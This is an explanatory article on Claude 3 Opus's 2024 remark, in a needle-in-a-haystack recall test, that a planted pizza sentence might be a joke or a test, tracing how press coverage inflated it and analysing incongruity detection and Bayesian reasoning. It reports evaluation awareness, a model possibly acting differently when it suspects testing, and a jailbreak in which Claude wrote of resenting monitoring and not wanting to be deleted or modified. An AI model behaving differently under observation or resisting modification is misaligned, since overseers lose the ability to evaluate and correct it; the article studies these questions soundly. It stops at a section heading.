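# Claude 3 Opus and the Pizza Sentence: When a Model Remarked That It Might Be Under Test

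## The long-document test and what Claude 3 Opus wrote

Claude 3 Opus is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 4 March 2024. It was the largest of the three models in the Claude 3 family. Anthropic's staff tested it by hiding one unrelated sentence in a long text and asking a question that only this sentence answered. In one trial, the hidden sentence was about pizza toppings. The model quoted it correctly, then added that it looked out of place and that somebody might have put it there as a joke or a test. Anthropic published the reply, the press reported it widely, and researchers still cite it as an early example of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

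A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a prompt (whatever the user has typed or pasted), it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) is Anthropic's model card for Opus and two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku. It describes the models, reports their test results, and explains the limits of this way of working. The model writes its answer in order and cannot go back to change it. It can make predictions only from the text in its context window, which is the amount it can take in at once. It also keeps no memory of earlier conversations, so each trial began afresh, and a run of similar questions across trials could not have led Opus to remark that it might be under test.

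At release, Anthropic offered the Claude 3 models with a context window of 200,000 tokens. Its December 2023 post *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* puts that length at around 500 pages.

A model that accepts 500 pages may still overlook much of the text. Greg Kamradt (2023) published a simple test for this in *Needle In A Haystack*. The tester places a random fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this with texts of different lengths and the fact at different depths. Kamradt tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 8 November 2023 and Claude 2.1, a predecessor of Claude 3, on 21 November. His charts, *LLM Context Length Testing*, cover 15 lengths by 15 depths for GPT-4 and 35 by 35 for Claude 2.1. Both models did worse as the text grew, and GPT-4 began to miss the fact when it was 10% to 50% of the way down.

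The haystack for Claude 2.1 consisted of essays by Paul Graham, a programmer and startup investor. The needle was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

### Anthropic's version of the test

The standard test always uses the same needle and the same collection of essays, so a high score could be partly due to that sentence or to Graham's prose. Anthropic changed both the needle and the documents for Claude 3.

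To build a prompt, the testers picked a needle and its matching question at random from 30 pairs. They then built a haystack from either the usual Graham essays or a crowd-sourced mix of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. They varied how many documents they included, up to 200,000 tokens, and how far down they placed the needle. For each combination of length and position, they made 20 variations, ten from each source, each with a fresh selection of articles. Finally, they added the line "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:" to the prompt.

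Opus found the needle in 99.4% of cases on average and in 98.3% at the full 200,000 tokens, compared with 94.5% and 92.7% for Claude 2.1.

A recall score measures only whether the model retrieved the right fact, so the remark about a joke or a test did not affect the score. Anthropic's staff found such remarks while reading sample answers from Opus. They described them in a short paragraph after the recall figures and printed one answer in full.

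### The reply, part by part

The printed answer is four sentences long. It opens with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:" and then quotes the needle, "The most delicious pizza topping combination is figs, prosciutto, and goat cheese", a claim attributed to an International Pizza Connoisseurs Association. The test required only this quotation.

The model then wrote that the pizza sentence seems "very out of place and unrelated to the rest of the content", which it said was about "programming languages, startups, and finding work you love". Anyone with the prompt could check this claim about the haystack.

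The model then guessed that somebody may have inserted the sentence "as a joke" or "to test if I was paying attention". It worded this cautiously ("I suspect", "may") and mentioned the joke first. Its only stated reason was, again, that the sentence does not fit the other topics. It also put "fact" in quotation marks, which suggests some doubt about the pizza claim itself as well as its location.

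In the last sentence, Claude 3 Opus returns to the question and notes that nothing else in the documents concerns pizza toppings. Someone who had asked in earnest would find that useful, since the answer depends on a single line.

The reply does not mention Anthropic, an evaluation, needles and haystacks, or what kind of system wrote it. The model referred to itself only in the phrases "I suspect" and "if I was paying attention".

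Opus may not have known the test by name, because Kamradt first ran it in November 2023 and the public web pages in Claude 3's training data go only as far as August 2023. Opus could still have had some exposure to it. The training data also included non-public material, some of it generated by Anthropic, and Anthropic wrote in its December post that it was constantly training Claude to be better calibrated on tasks like this one.

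### The supplied opening line

The first line of the reply matches, word for word, the line that the testers appended to the prompt, so that wording was probably not the model's own.

The technique comes from the December post, in which Anthropic reported adding a nearly identical sentence, with "context" in place of "documents", to the start of Claude's response. Claude 2.1's score on the original test rose from 27% to 98%. Simon Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, a short note on that post, explained that the sentence went at the very end of the prompt, after the label that opens the assistant's turn. Because the model predicts each token from all the text so far, it continues from the sentence's final colon much as if it had written the sentence itself.

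The testers probably did the same with Claude 3, since the card cites the December post as the method it follows. If so, the "full response" in the card is the testers' line followed by the model's text, and Opus's own text would begin at the quotation mark before "The most delicious". Alternatively, the line may have been in the user's part of the prompt, and Opus may have copied it before answering.

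The supplied line commits the reply to starting with a quotation. Anthropic added it because it reduced refusals, and Claude 2.1 had been especially reluctant to answer from a sentence that clashed with its surroundings. The testers' choice therefore explains why the answer comes first and the doubts afterwards, and this order cannot show when in its processing the model registered something odd. Without the line, the doubts might have come first, or Opus might have declined to answer.

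The line also hints at a needle-in-a-haystack test, since it implies a set of documents in which one sentence matters more than the others. But the prompt, at least in its published part, calls for only that sentence, so everything from "However" onward is extra.

Anthropic first captioned its recall chart with a phrase about diverse document sources and needles. A later edition of the card replaced that phrase with "with a modified prompt", which Anthropic also used when it reported near-perfect recall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a successor model, in June 2024. The pizza reply is the same in both editions.

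### What Anthropic left out

The pizza sentence was almost certainly placed in a selection of Graham's essays, though Anthropic did not state which of its two haystacks held it. The summary in the model's reply fits Graham's work. He usually writes about programming languages and startups, and one of his best-known essays is about how to do what you love. The model is unlikely to have summarized the other haystack, a mix of encyclopedia articles and legal, financial and medical papers, in that way.

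The surrounding text was by one author, in one voice, on a handful of recurring subjects, so the needle, a sentence about figs and prosciutto, stands out more there than it would among Wikipedia articles on unrelated topics.

There is no such clue for several other details, most importantly how often Opus made remarks of this kind. Anthropic gave no number, writing only that they occurred "in certain instances" or, in the launch announcement as AIwire (2024) relayed it, "in some cases".

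"Certain instances" could mean a few answers or many. Suppose the testers used a grid of 15 lengths and 15 depths, as Kamradt did for GPT-4. At 20 variations per combination, Opus would have produced 4,500 answers. Half of those would have involved Graham's essays, and about one in 30 of that half would have involved the pizza needle, which makes roughly 75 answers with that pairing. The real grid may have been larger or smaller, but the pairing probably came up many times. A remark about a joke or a test would be a curiosity if it appeared in two of those 75 answers, but a settled habit of the model if it appeared in 40.

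Anthropic did not publish the full prompt either. The card includes the appended line but not the exact question about pizza toppings or any accompanying instructions. An instruction to point out anything unusual in the documents would make the remark much less interesting. Nothing suggests there was one, and the staff's evident surprise makes one less likely, but the published material does not rule it out.

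The length of the text in the pizza trial is also missing. It could have been anywhere in the testers' range, which went up to 200,000 tokens. Most readers would easily spot a stray sentence in a few pages of essays, but doing so in 500 pages is harder.

The same goes for the needle's position. A sentence about pizza in the middle of a paragraph on programming interrupts the argument. Between two essays, it might look more like a stray caption or leftover text from a web page. Its distance from the question could also have mattered, since depth strongly affected recall in the earlier tests of GPT-4.

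Anthropic printed one reply out of an unstated number, and it had good reason to pick a vivid one. Other replies may have been vaguer, perhaps noting that the needle did not belong without guessing that it was a test. Such replies would still fit the card's general description, that the model acknowledged the needle was probably not part of the original document. The card also attributes the behaviour only to samples from Opus and does not indicate whether anyone checked Sonnet's and Haiku's answers for it.

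Later retellings have not filled these gaps. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, some with new details obtained from the researchers involved. Its account of the pizza reply draws on a public post by one of Anthropic's staff and does not add the reply's frequency, the full prompt, the length of the text or the needle's position.

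## How the remark was reported in March 2024

Claude 3 Opus wrote that it suspected a joke or a test. On the day of the model's release, a newsletter told readers that Claude "knew". Journalists added some of that certainty, but Anthropic and one of its employees had already added a good deal in their own accounts.

### Three accounts from Anthropic

Anthropic published the model card alongside the Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024. In the paragraph above the pizza reply, Anthropic credited Opus with "a remarkable ability to identify the synthetic nature of the task". "Identify" implies that Opus was right, but Opus had claimed only a suspicion, which could have been wrong. The staff knew the guess was correct because they had planted the sentence, and they wrote as if the model had known it too. Their description also left out Opus's mention of a joke, which readers could find in the reply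 just below.

The launch announcement came out the same day, and AIwire reissued it as a press release. Anthropic wrote that Opus in some cases "even identified the limitations of the evaluation itself" by recognising that a human "appeared" to have inserted the needle. The pizza reply does not mention any limitations of the evaluation. Opus remarked that a sentence did not fit, and Anthropic concluded that a test built on such sentences has a weakness. The claim that a human did it was also Anthropic's, since Opus did not say who had inserted the sentence. The announcement did keep some of the model's caution with the word "appeared".

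Most of the later coverage goes back to a post on X by Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic (someone who writes and tests instructions for models). Albert called the episode a "fun story" from internal testing. He first wrote that Opus "seemed to suspect" that Anthropic was running an evaluation on it. After quoting the reply in full, he made the much stronger claim that Opus had recognised that "this had to be an artificial test constructed by us".

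Albert's sentence differs from Opus's reply on nearly every point. He replaced "may" with "had to be", kept only one of Opus's two explanations, and named Anthropic's own staff, though Opus had named nobody. He also called the behaviour "meta-awareness" without defining the term.

Albert described the haystack as a random collection of documents, although it almost certainly consisted of Paul Graham's essays. His description probably made the remark look harder to produce than it was.

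### From "suspect" to "knew"

The technology news site VentureBeat reproduced the whole post on launch day, so its readers could check the summary against the reply. The article itself is fairly restrained. It says the model "seemed to detect the fact that it was being tested", and notes that language models are not conscious as far as anyone knows and that Opus could have learned about this kind of test from its training data. The page's URL is less careful and uses the word "knew". One sentence in the article also goes from the remark to thinking about thinking, and then to "an apparent new level of self-awareness".

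That day, the newsletter aimodels-fyi (2024) went further in *Anthropic's new LLM told prompters it knew they were testing it*, putting "I think you're testing me" in quotation marks in the headline. Those words do not appear in Opus's published reply, which does not address the testers. The same phrase appeared nineteen months later in the headline of Nolan (2025), *‘I think you’re testing me’*, which reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often understood when it was being tested. That model did address its testers, telling them it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening.

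On 5 March, Future Timeline (2024) wrote that the AI seemed to "know" that it "existed within a simulated environment". The model had been given a set of essays with one extra sentence inserted, and nothing in its reply concerned where or how it existed.

*Smarter than GPT-4*, an article in New Atlas, had a headline saying that Claude 3 had caught researchers testing it, and its opening described "a chilling moment" when the model realised what was going on. The model's line about a joke or a test, quoted further down, is much milder than that description. Opus had also made such remarks more than once, so there was no single moment.

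The business magazine Entrepreneur had the most faithful summary, under one of the grander headlines. In *An OpenAI Rival Developed a Model That Appears to Have 'Metacognition'*, Shibu wrote that Opus had noticed something out of place and hypothesised that it was either a joke or a test. But the article described a capability that nobody had seen in public before, whereas Albert had said that he personally had never seen a language model do this. It also stated that the model appears to recognise "when it is being tested". One reply about pizza cannot establish such a general ability, because a model that had it would also have to not suspect a test when there is none.

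Futurism's *Researcher Startled When AI Seemingly Realizes It's Being Tested* took the story from Ars Technica, another technology site, and changed what Albert had claimed. Futurism reported him as saying he had seen evidence that Claude 3 was self-aware. His post does not use that term, and it sounds pleased rather than startled. Futurism's headline does include the word "seemingly", and the article noted that many experts were sceptical.

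Live Science's *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'*, which looks back on the March launch, omits the possibility of a joke even from its paraphrase of the reply. In that version, the model said it suspected that somebody had put the sentence there as part of a test, and the article states outright that the model "realized it was being tested". Live Science and Shibu also repeated Albert's description of the documents as random.

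The table compares the main wordings. Its last column covers only each writer's own description, not the reply, which several of them also printed.

| Account | Date | What Opus did | Joke mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply itself | Published 4 March | "I suspect", "may have been inserted" | Yes |
| Anthropic, model card | 4 March | "identify the synthetic nature of the task" | No |
| Launch announcement, from AIwire | 4 March | recognised that the needle "appeared to be artificially inserted" | No |
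| Albert's post on X | 4 March | recognised that it "had to be an artificial test" | No |
| VentureBeat | 4 March | "seemed to detect the fact that it was being tested" | No |
| New Atlas | At launch | "realized that it was being evaluated" | No |
| Shibu | Launch week | "hypothesized" | Yes |
| Live Science | After March | "realized it was being tested" | No |

Opus named two possible reasons for the pizza sentence, a joke or a test, and did not choose between them. The joke was the wrong guess, so a retelling that keeps only the test makes the model look more accurate than it was, as well as more certain. It also removes the sign that Opus was searching for an explanation. People put silly sentences in documents for fun, and a reader who guesses that this has happened need not believe that anybody is evaluating them.

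### First reactions

Albert's post drew quick replies on X. Tim Sweeney, who runs the video-game company Epic Games, answered "Whoa". Shibu reported that the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote of the fine line between a "fun story" and an "existentially terrifying horrorshow".

The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell called the remark "fairly terrifying" and, unlike Miller, gave a reason. She argued that if a model can tell that a person is manipulating it, it may then decide whether to obey. Shibu included Mitchell's alarm but left out her argument, so Entrepreneur's readers could not tell that she was worried about what such an ability might lead to. The pizza reply was not an example of the disobedience Mitchell feared, since Opus answered the question.

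Other researchers, including Jim Fan of the chip company Nvidia and Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, soon offered more ordinary explanations based on how such models learn. Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar case to Live Science. He was not surprised that a language model could spot out-of-context text. He called this a clean, well-specified problem that does not depend on remembering facts accurately. He expected models to keep getting better at it, but he saw no evidence of self-reflection.

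Russell explained why with the mirror test, in which researchers put a red dot on an animal where it can see the dot only in a mirror. If the animal looks at its reflection and then touches the dot on its own body, they take this as a sign that it recognises itself. A robot that watched an orangutan do this and copied the movement in front of a mirror would also pass, without having to understand that the reflection is its own. Russell added that people who find a task suspiciously easy often ask whether it is a test, so a model that has learned to write as people do will sometimes write the same.

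This is a good argument against inferring self-awareness from the remark. It does not establish that copying is the whole explanation. Establishing that would take evidence about what Opus learned in training or what happened inside it as it wrote. Russell conceded that it was "neat" for the model to produce the line in the right context.

### Claude 3 on consciousness and death

A second story about Claude 3 began to circulate on the evening of the launch. In *Claude 3 claims it's conscious, doesn't want to die or be modified*, Mikhail Samin (2024) reported that if a user tells the model nobody is looking, it will write a story about an AI assistant that longs to be free of constant monitoring. When he told it that its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would be deleted, it replied as if it were about to die. Samin found this deeply unsettling and said he hoped the model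 did not really feel anything. He described the character he was talking to as a mask, quite different from the usual assistant.

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London used Samin's prompt two days later to start a much longer conversation with Opus, held on 6 and 7 March. He published the full transcript, about 43,000 words on embodiment, selfhood, suffering and Buddhist ideas of the self, in *A Conversation on Consciousness with Anthropic's Claude* (Shanahan, 2024). He told readers that the conversation opened with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's usual restrictions, and he put "consciousness" in quotation marks when he applied it to the model.

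News headlines were less careful. One story, which survives in a Lifeboat Foundation repost titled *New AI Claude 3 Declares That It’s Alive and Fears Death*, called the professed fear of death the "grabbiest" thing about the new chatbot. Futurism then opened its account of the pizza test by noting that Claude 3 had already made headlines by claiming to fear death. Live Science began its article by describing the model as "pontificating about its existence and realizing when it was being tested".

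The stories were easy to merge because they concerned the same model in the same week, and both seemed to be about a machine that had noticed people watching it. But they have little in common as evidence. Samin's prompt set up a scene of secrecy and surveillance, and the model wrote a story to match. In the pizza trial, the published part of the prompt asked only for a sentence about toppings, and Opus brought up the possibility of a test on its own. The pizza remark therefore cannot be explained as playing along with a user who wanted to hear about an AI's inner life.

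What Claude 3 wrote about its feelings also changed with the prompt. It wrote to Samin that it had feelings. Live Science quoted another conversation, posted on Reddit, in which a user invited the model to think about anything it liked and it wrote that it does not "experience emotions or sensations directly". The two statements cannot both be accurate reports of the same model's inner state. Neither is relevant to whether a line about figs and prosciutto looked out of place among essays on startups.

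### Was it marketing?

The story was good publicity for Anthropic, and a sceptic can point to where it appeared. Anthropic put it in the launch announcement, in a passage advertising near-perfect recall, and introduced it with the word "even". Albert worked for the company and posted on launch day. Shibu mentioned in the same article that Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $750 million, which would give it good reason to welcome headlines about a model clever enough to notice it was being tested.

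Albert ended his post by saying that the industry needed to move from artificial tests to more realistic ones. In the model card, Anthropic warned that the task's contrived nature could become a limitation as models improved. Both comments make Anthropic's recall score look a little less impressive, since a needle that stands out so clearly may be easier to find than a fact in a real document.

The lesson could also be read as a boast, however, and New Atlas read it that way, calling Claude perhaps "too sharp" for the tests that companies were using. Shibu quoted Albert's sentence only as far as "very cool to see", leaving out the part about better tests. Anthropic seems to have come across something odd and described it in the flattering language of a product launch. None of this is evidence that the company staged the reply or trained Opus to produce it.

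### Five claims in one story

Readers of the coverage could easily have taken five separate claims for one. The most modest is that Opus noticed a sentence that did not fit the surrounding text. Another is that it inferred why the sentence was there, which requires some idea of what people do with documents and why. The headlines about self-awareness and metacognition add the claim that the model has some grasp of what it is or of its own processing.

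A model would have to tell tests apart from ordinary use to recognise "when it is being tested", as Shibu put it, and nobody can judge from a test alone whether it can do so. Mitchell worried that a model might act on that recognition, behaving differently because it had concluded that somebody was testing it.

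## Noticing that a sentence does not belong

When Opus wrote that the pizza sentence seemed "very out of place", it was reporting an incongruity. Incongruity detection means noticing that a piece of text does not fit the text around it. The needle-in-a-haystack test scores retrieval instead, and a model can do either without the other.

The question in the pizza trial was about pizza toppings, and by Opus's account only one sentence in the documents mentioned them. A model can find such a sentence by matching words, as a search box does. Chroma, which makes database software for AI applications, notes on its research page that needle tests typically measure this kind of direct word matching. A search box would find the pizza sentence as easily in a cookbook as in a set of startup essays, without measuring how well it fits in either. A model could also notice an out-of-place sentence while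 answering a question about something else.

Opus retrieved nearly every needle, but Anthropic reported that it commented on their oddness in only some of its answers. Opus may have noticed the oddness in other trials without mentioning it.

### Surprisal, and why it does not produce a comment

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Surprisal measures how unexpected the actual next token was, given those probabilities:

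surprisal = −log₂(probability)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new sentence in an essay about startups begins "The most". If the model gives "important" a probability of 1 in 20, that word would have a surprisal of 4.3 bits. "Delicious", at 1 in 1,000, would have 10 bits. If "pizza" follows at 1 in 30, surprisal falls to 4.9 bits, and if "topping" comes next at 1 in 8, it falls to 3. Once "delicious pizza" is in the text, more words about food are no longer unlikely, so surprisal peaks where the topic changes and then drops, even though the whole sentence is in the wrong place.

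Ordinary writing has these peaks too. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) reports that surprisal is higher just after the boundaries of paragraphs, sentences and smaller units, and lower just before them. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) reports similar spikes at the start of sentences and paragraphs in several languages. Some of the surprisal at "The most delicious" would therefore have come from its position at the start of a sentence, whatever the sentence was about.

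An improbable word need not be odd, either. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, point out that any particular bridge deal has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁸, yet players aren't surprised by the deal they get. An unlikely name is normal in "I was born in …, a small village", where every possible name is unlikely, but anything except "York" is strange in "I was born in New … City". Their measure takes each word that was likelier than the one that appeared and adds up the differences in probability. A word with a probability of 1 in 100 scores 0.98 if a single alternative had the other 99%, and zero if it was one of 100 equally likely words. Most pizza toppings are unlikely at any given place in a list of them, so "figs" is not very odd there on this measure, even though it may be very improbable. The measure did somewhat better than raw probability at finding grammatical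 errors. But it scores one word at a time, and the pizza sentence is out of place mostly because of its topic.

Neither number by itself leads to a comment. An observer calculates surprisal from the model's predictions, and nothing in the model's normal operation copies it into the answer. The model can remark on the mismatch only if some information about it reaches the point where the model writes, and if training has made such a remark likely there.

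*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) measured the internal effect and the remark separately in 19 open-weight models. In 10,100 trials per model, a program replaced every "the" in the model's answers to simple factual questions with an unrelated word such as "scarf" as the model wrote them. Surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The model chose those tokens itself, so the rise means that it had become less sure how to continue.

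Models explicitly remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of their answers, and those with a larger rise did not remark on it more often. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but commented in 13% of its answers, while Qwen2.5-14B, with a third of that rise, commented in 46%. Cetoli found no clear relation between remarks and model size, but models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that training has a lot to do with whether a model comments. These results compare only loosely with the Opus case, in which the model was reading one intact sentence in a prompt. Here the words were swapped in the model's own output, and most of the answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word.

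### What made the pizza sentence stand out

The sentence is about food, while the documents were about programming, startups and work. Its tone is also out of place, because it presents a matter of taste as a settled finding, as an advertisement or a parody might. It credits the finding to the International Pizza Connoisseurs Association, which sounds invented. It has no pronoun that refers back and no connecting word such as "however" or "for example", so nothing links it to the sentences around it.

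Kamradt's original needle is less conspicuous than the pizza sentence. Startup essays often mention San Francisco, so a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park could pass for an aside by the author.

The prompt also made it easier for Opus to notice that the sentence did not belong. A question about pizza toppings clashes with a collection of essays on startups, whether or not one of them contains an answer, and it directs the model to the one place where pizza comes up. The supplied opening line then commits the model to quoting that sentence, so when the comment begins, the sentence stands by itself at the end of the text. Opus only had to compare it with the general subject of the documents, which is far easier than noticing a stray line while reading 500 pages for some other purpose.

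A tester could look for the harder skill by leaving the pizza sentence in place, asking about startups, and seeing whether the model mentions the pizza. Many models probably wouldn't, judging by the experiments in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026). Shin gave four models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding. The models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but between 8% (GPT-4o) and 53% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the time when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

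Those findings were important but not out of place, so a second experiment in the same preprint is closer to the pizza trial. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 54% of cases. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the four models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases. The set had only 12 images, and a later check found two duplicates and two that were not X-rays, though Shin found that the direction of the results held without them. A model may have registered the star without mentioning it, so these figures measure only reporting. Still, they make it risky to assume that Opus would have mentioned the pizza if nobody had asked about it.

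### Claude 2.1's refusals and the caution hypothesis

Three months before the pizza reply, Anthropic had dealt with out-of-place sentences as a problem. When asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, Claude 2.1 often answered that the essay had no definitive answer, although the text it was given included the Dolores Park sentence.

Anthropic reproduced the behaviour by adding a line that declared 23 May "National Needle Hunting Day" to the middle of a United States government spending bill. Claude 2.1 found the line but was reluctant to state that the holiday was real, so the low score reflected its unwillingness to rely on the line.

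Anthropic attributed this to training Claude 2.1 to make fewer unsupported claims, which included declining to answer when a document didn't contain enough information. The company believed this training had the side effect of making the model less likely to answer based on a single sentence that looked out of place.

To check, Anthropic asked Claude 2.1 about a sentence that belonged in its essay, in which Graham mentions taking a snapshot of his company's website a few hours before Yahoo announced that it was buying the company. Claude 2.1 answered correctly wherever the essay appeared in the long text, without the extra line in the prompt.

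The comparison supports Anthropic's explanation, but the two questions differ in more than whether the sentence fits its text. The Yahoo question repeats nine consecutive words of the sentence that answers it. The San Francisco question asks for the "most fun" thing, but the needle is about the "best" thing, so a cautious reader might say that the text doesn't quite answer it. Graham's essay was also public, so Claude 2.1 could have been trained on it. A cleaner test would put the same sentence into one text where it fits and another where it doesn't, then ask the same question about both.

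Opus's remark may come from the same caution that made Claude 2.1 decline. Anthropic trained both models, and because the supplied line ruled out opening with a refusal, Opus could have expressed its doubt as a comment instead. The quotation marks around "fact" fit this reading, and so does Claude 2.1's response about the holiday, which it found and then doubted. The Claude 3 model card also has an unrelated example in which Opus hedges where Claude 2.1 gives a wrong answer.

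All of this evidence is circumstantial. In the card, Anthropic presents the pizza remark as a sign of ability and does not connect it with caution. The smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, also count against the hypothesis, since they presumably had similar training but Anthropic reported no such remarks from them, perhaps because nobody looked. Caution would explain why Opus expressed a doubt, but not why it guessed that the sentence might be a joke or a test.

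### Experiments with planted and contradictory text

The recent experiment closest to the pizza trial involves reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest into the chains of thought of four such models. They told each model that somebody had added a step and asked it to say where. On a set of difficult exam questions, the rate at which models found the sentence ranged from 42.5% for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.5% for Qwen3-235B. Accuracy was in the low single digits when a step had been deleted or paraphrased instead.

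In one case, Qwen explained that the rainforest sentence had nothing to do with the mathematical problem and appeared unexpectedly, which is close to what Opus wrote about the pizza. But Qwen had been warned that there was something to find. In trials without a warning, the models did not comment even when the researchers deleted half of the working or replaced all of it with another model's. None of those trials included the rainforest sentence, so the researchers did not test the condition most like Opus's, an irrelevant sentence with no warning.

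Napa and colleagues also ran the warned test on reasoning that a different model had written. The models did about as well as they had on their own, and the researchers concluded that success came from a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning. A model apparently doesn't need special familiarity with its own way of thinking to catch an irrelevant sentence.

Contradictions are harder to catch than changes of subject, at least for some models. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes 380 sets of incompatible statements about where places lie on a fictional map. The prompt let a model either work out how two places were related or point out that the statements conflicted. GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. Each statement in such a set looks fine alone, so a model has to combine several to find the conflict,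 whereas the subject of the pizza sentence was enough to show that it did not belong.

### A needle that fits, and a genuine sentence that does not

If the testers had hidden a plausible claim about how founders choose their first customers, Opus could have retrieved it just as well but would have had nothing to remark on. A sentence is incongruous only relative to the text around it, so Opus could not use this ability to detect an inserted sentence that fits.

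In a similar test, Napa and colleagues replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step. They warned the models that someone might have altered the working and asked whether anyone had. Accuracy fell below 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

People miss such sentences too. For *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021) took short passages from Wikipedia and news articles and replaced one sentence in about half of them with a sentence from a similar document. The best model of the time correctly judged whether a Wikipedia passage contained an intruder in 81.7% of cases. It had trained on Wikipedia examples. The same kind of model trained on news scored only 66.6%, the same as paid human volunteers. Answering "no intruder" every time would have scored 57.3%. In 177 of the altered passages,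 all five human readers agreed that nothing was wrong.

All five readers also made the opposite error, judging 11 untouched passages incoherent because a web address or a reference interrupted the flow. They were right that something did not fit, but nobody had planted it. Long documents contain plenty of stray text, including captions, advertisements and lines pasted into the wrong file. A model that flags such text as out of place is right, and it goes wrong only if it concludes that somebody inserted the text on purpose. When Anthropic wrote that Opus had acknowledged the needle was probably not part of the original document, it credited the model with a conclusion about the sentence's origin that a poor fit alone does not establish.

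## Inferring that the sentence was a joke or a test

Most text that ends up in the wrong document gets there by accident. To conclude that someone added an out-of-place sentence on purpose, a reader needs some idea of why people hide lines in documents and some reason to think this is one of those cases.

Accounts of Opus's reply tend to run together three claims, each of which goes further than the one before:

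1. A person inserted the pizza sentence on purpose.
2. The purpose was to test the reader.
3. The reader was Claude, and the testers were the people who made it.

Opus suspected that the sentence might have been inserted deliberately, as a joke or a test. It named nobody when it wrote "may have been inserted", but a joke or a test needs somebody to set it up. It did not state that Anthropic was testing Claude. The phrase "if I was paying attention" does make Opus the target of the possible test, but a student could have written the same about a teacher.

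Opus also had little reason to think that its makers in particular were testing it. Companies try out a model before they rely on it, and Kamradt, an outsider, ran his needle test on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Somebody might also have planted the line to test human readers, long before the documents reached a model. The rock band Van Halen did this with a clause in its concert contracts that banned brown M&Ms from the dressing room. The singer, David Lee Roth, later explained that if he found brown ones backstage, he knew the promoter had not read the technical requirements carefully.

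Several retellings, like Albert's post, specify who was doing the testing, which Opus did not. VentureBeat presented the remark as a suspicion but had Opus telling the researchers that they were testing it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes Opus as "spontaneously reasoning about being tested" and cites this in a discussion of how well models understand their own nature and context. "Spontaneously" is fair, judging by the published prompt. But the description leaves out the joke and makes half a sentence of guesswork sound like extended reasoning about the model's own situation.

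### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far evidence should shift belief between rival explanations. Each explanation starts with a probability, called the prior. The first step is multiplying each prior by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. Dividing each product by the total of all the products then gives the new probabilities, called posteriors.

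Suppose a reader finds one stray sentence in a long set of documents. Accidents are common, so the reader assigns a prior of 0.90 to misfiled text, 0.04 to a joke and 0.06 to a test (all numbers here are invented). The reader then notices that the sentence exactly answers the question that came with the documents. The likelihood of this match is 0.01 if the text was misfiled, since it would be a coincidence; 0.2 if the sentence was a joke, since a joker might want somebody to find it; and 0.8 if it was a test, since testers usually ask about what they have planted.

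| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of an exact match | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiled text | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.14 |
| Joke | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Test | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.74 |

The probability of a test rises from 6% to 74%. The probability that the sentence was either a joke or a test is 86%, so the reader can be more confident that somebody planted it than that it was a test. The reader should be even less confident that Anthropic was testing Claude. If 40% of such tests came from the model's own makers (another invented figure), the probability would be about 30%.

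Nearly all of the shift comes from the match between the question and the needle. The priors already account for the sentence's oddness, and they make an accident by far the most likely explanation. If the user had asked about startups instead, the pizza sentence would be just as odd, but the likelihoods of a stray sentence that does not answer the question would be 0.99, 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of misfiled text would then rise to 95%, and the probability of a test would fall to about 1%.

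The result depends heavily on the 0.01 likelihood for misfiled text. People sometimes ask about a stray note because they remember seeing it in their files. If that raises the likelihood to 0.1, an accident again becomes the leading explanation, at 62%, with a test at 33%. Opus's "I suspect" and "may" were therefore about as strong as the evidence allowed, and Albert's "had to be" was too strong.

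However, Opus cited only the poor fit, which is weaker evidence than the match. The match may still have influenced the answer, since a model's stated reason need not be what produced its words. Or Opus may have had a stock guess about jokes and tests that it applied to anything odd enough. The example shows what a careful reader could conclude from the prompt, not what Opus computed.

### Where the idea of a test could have come from

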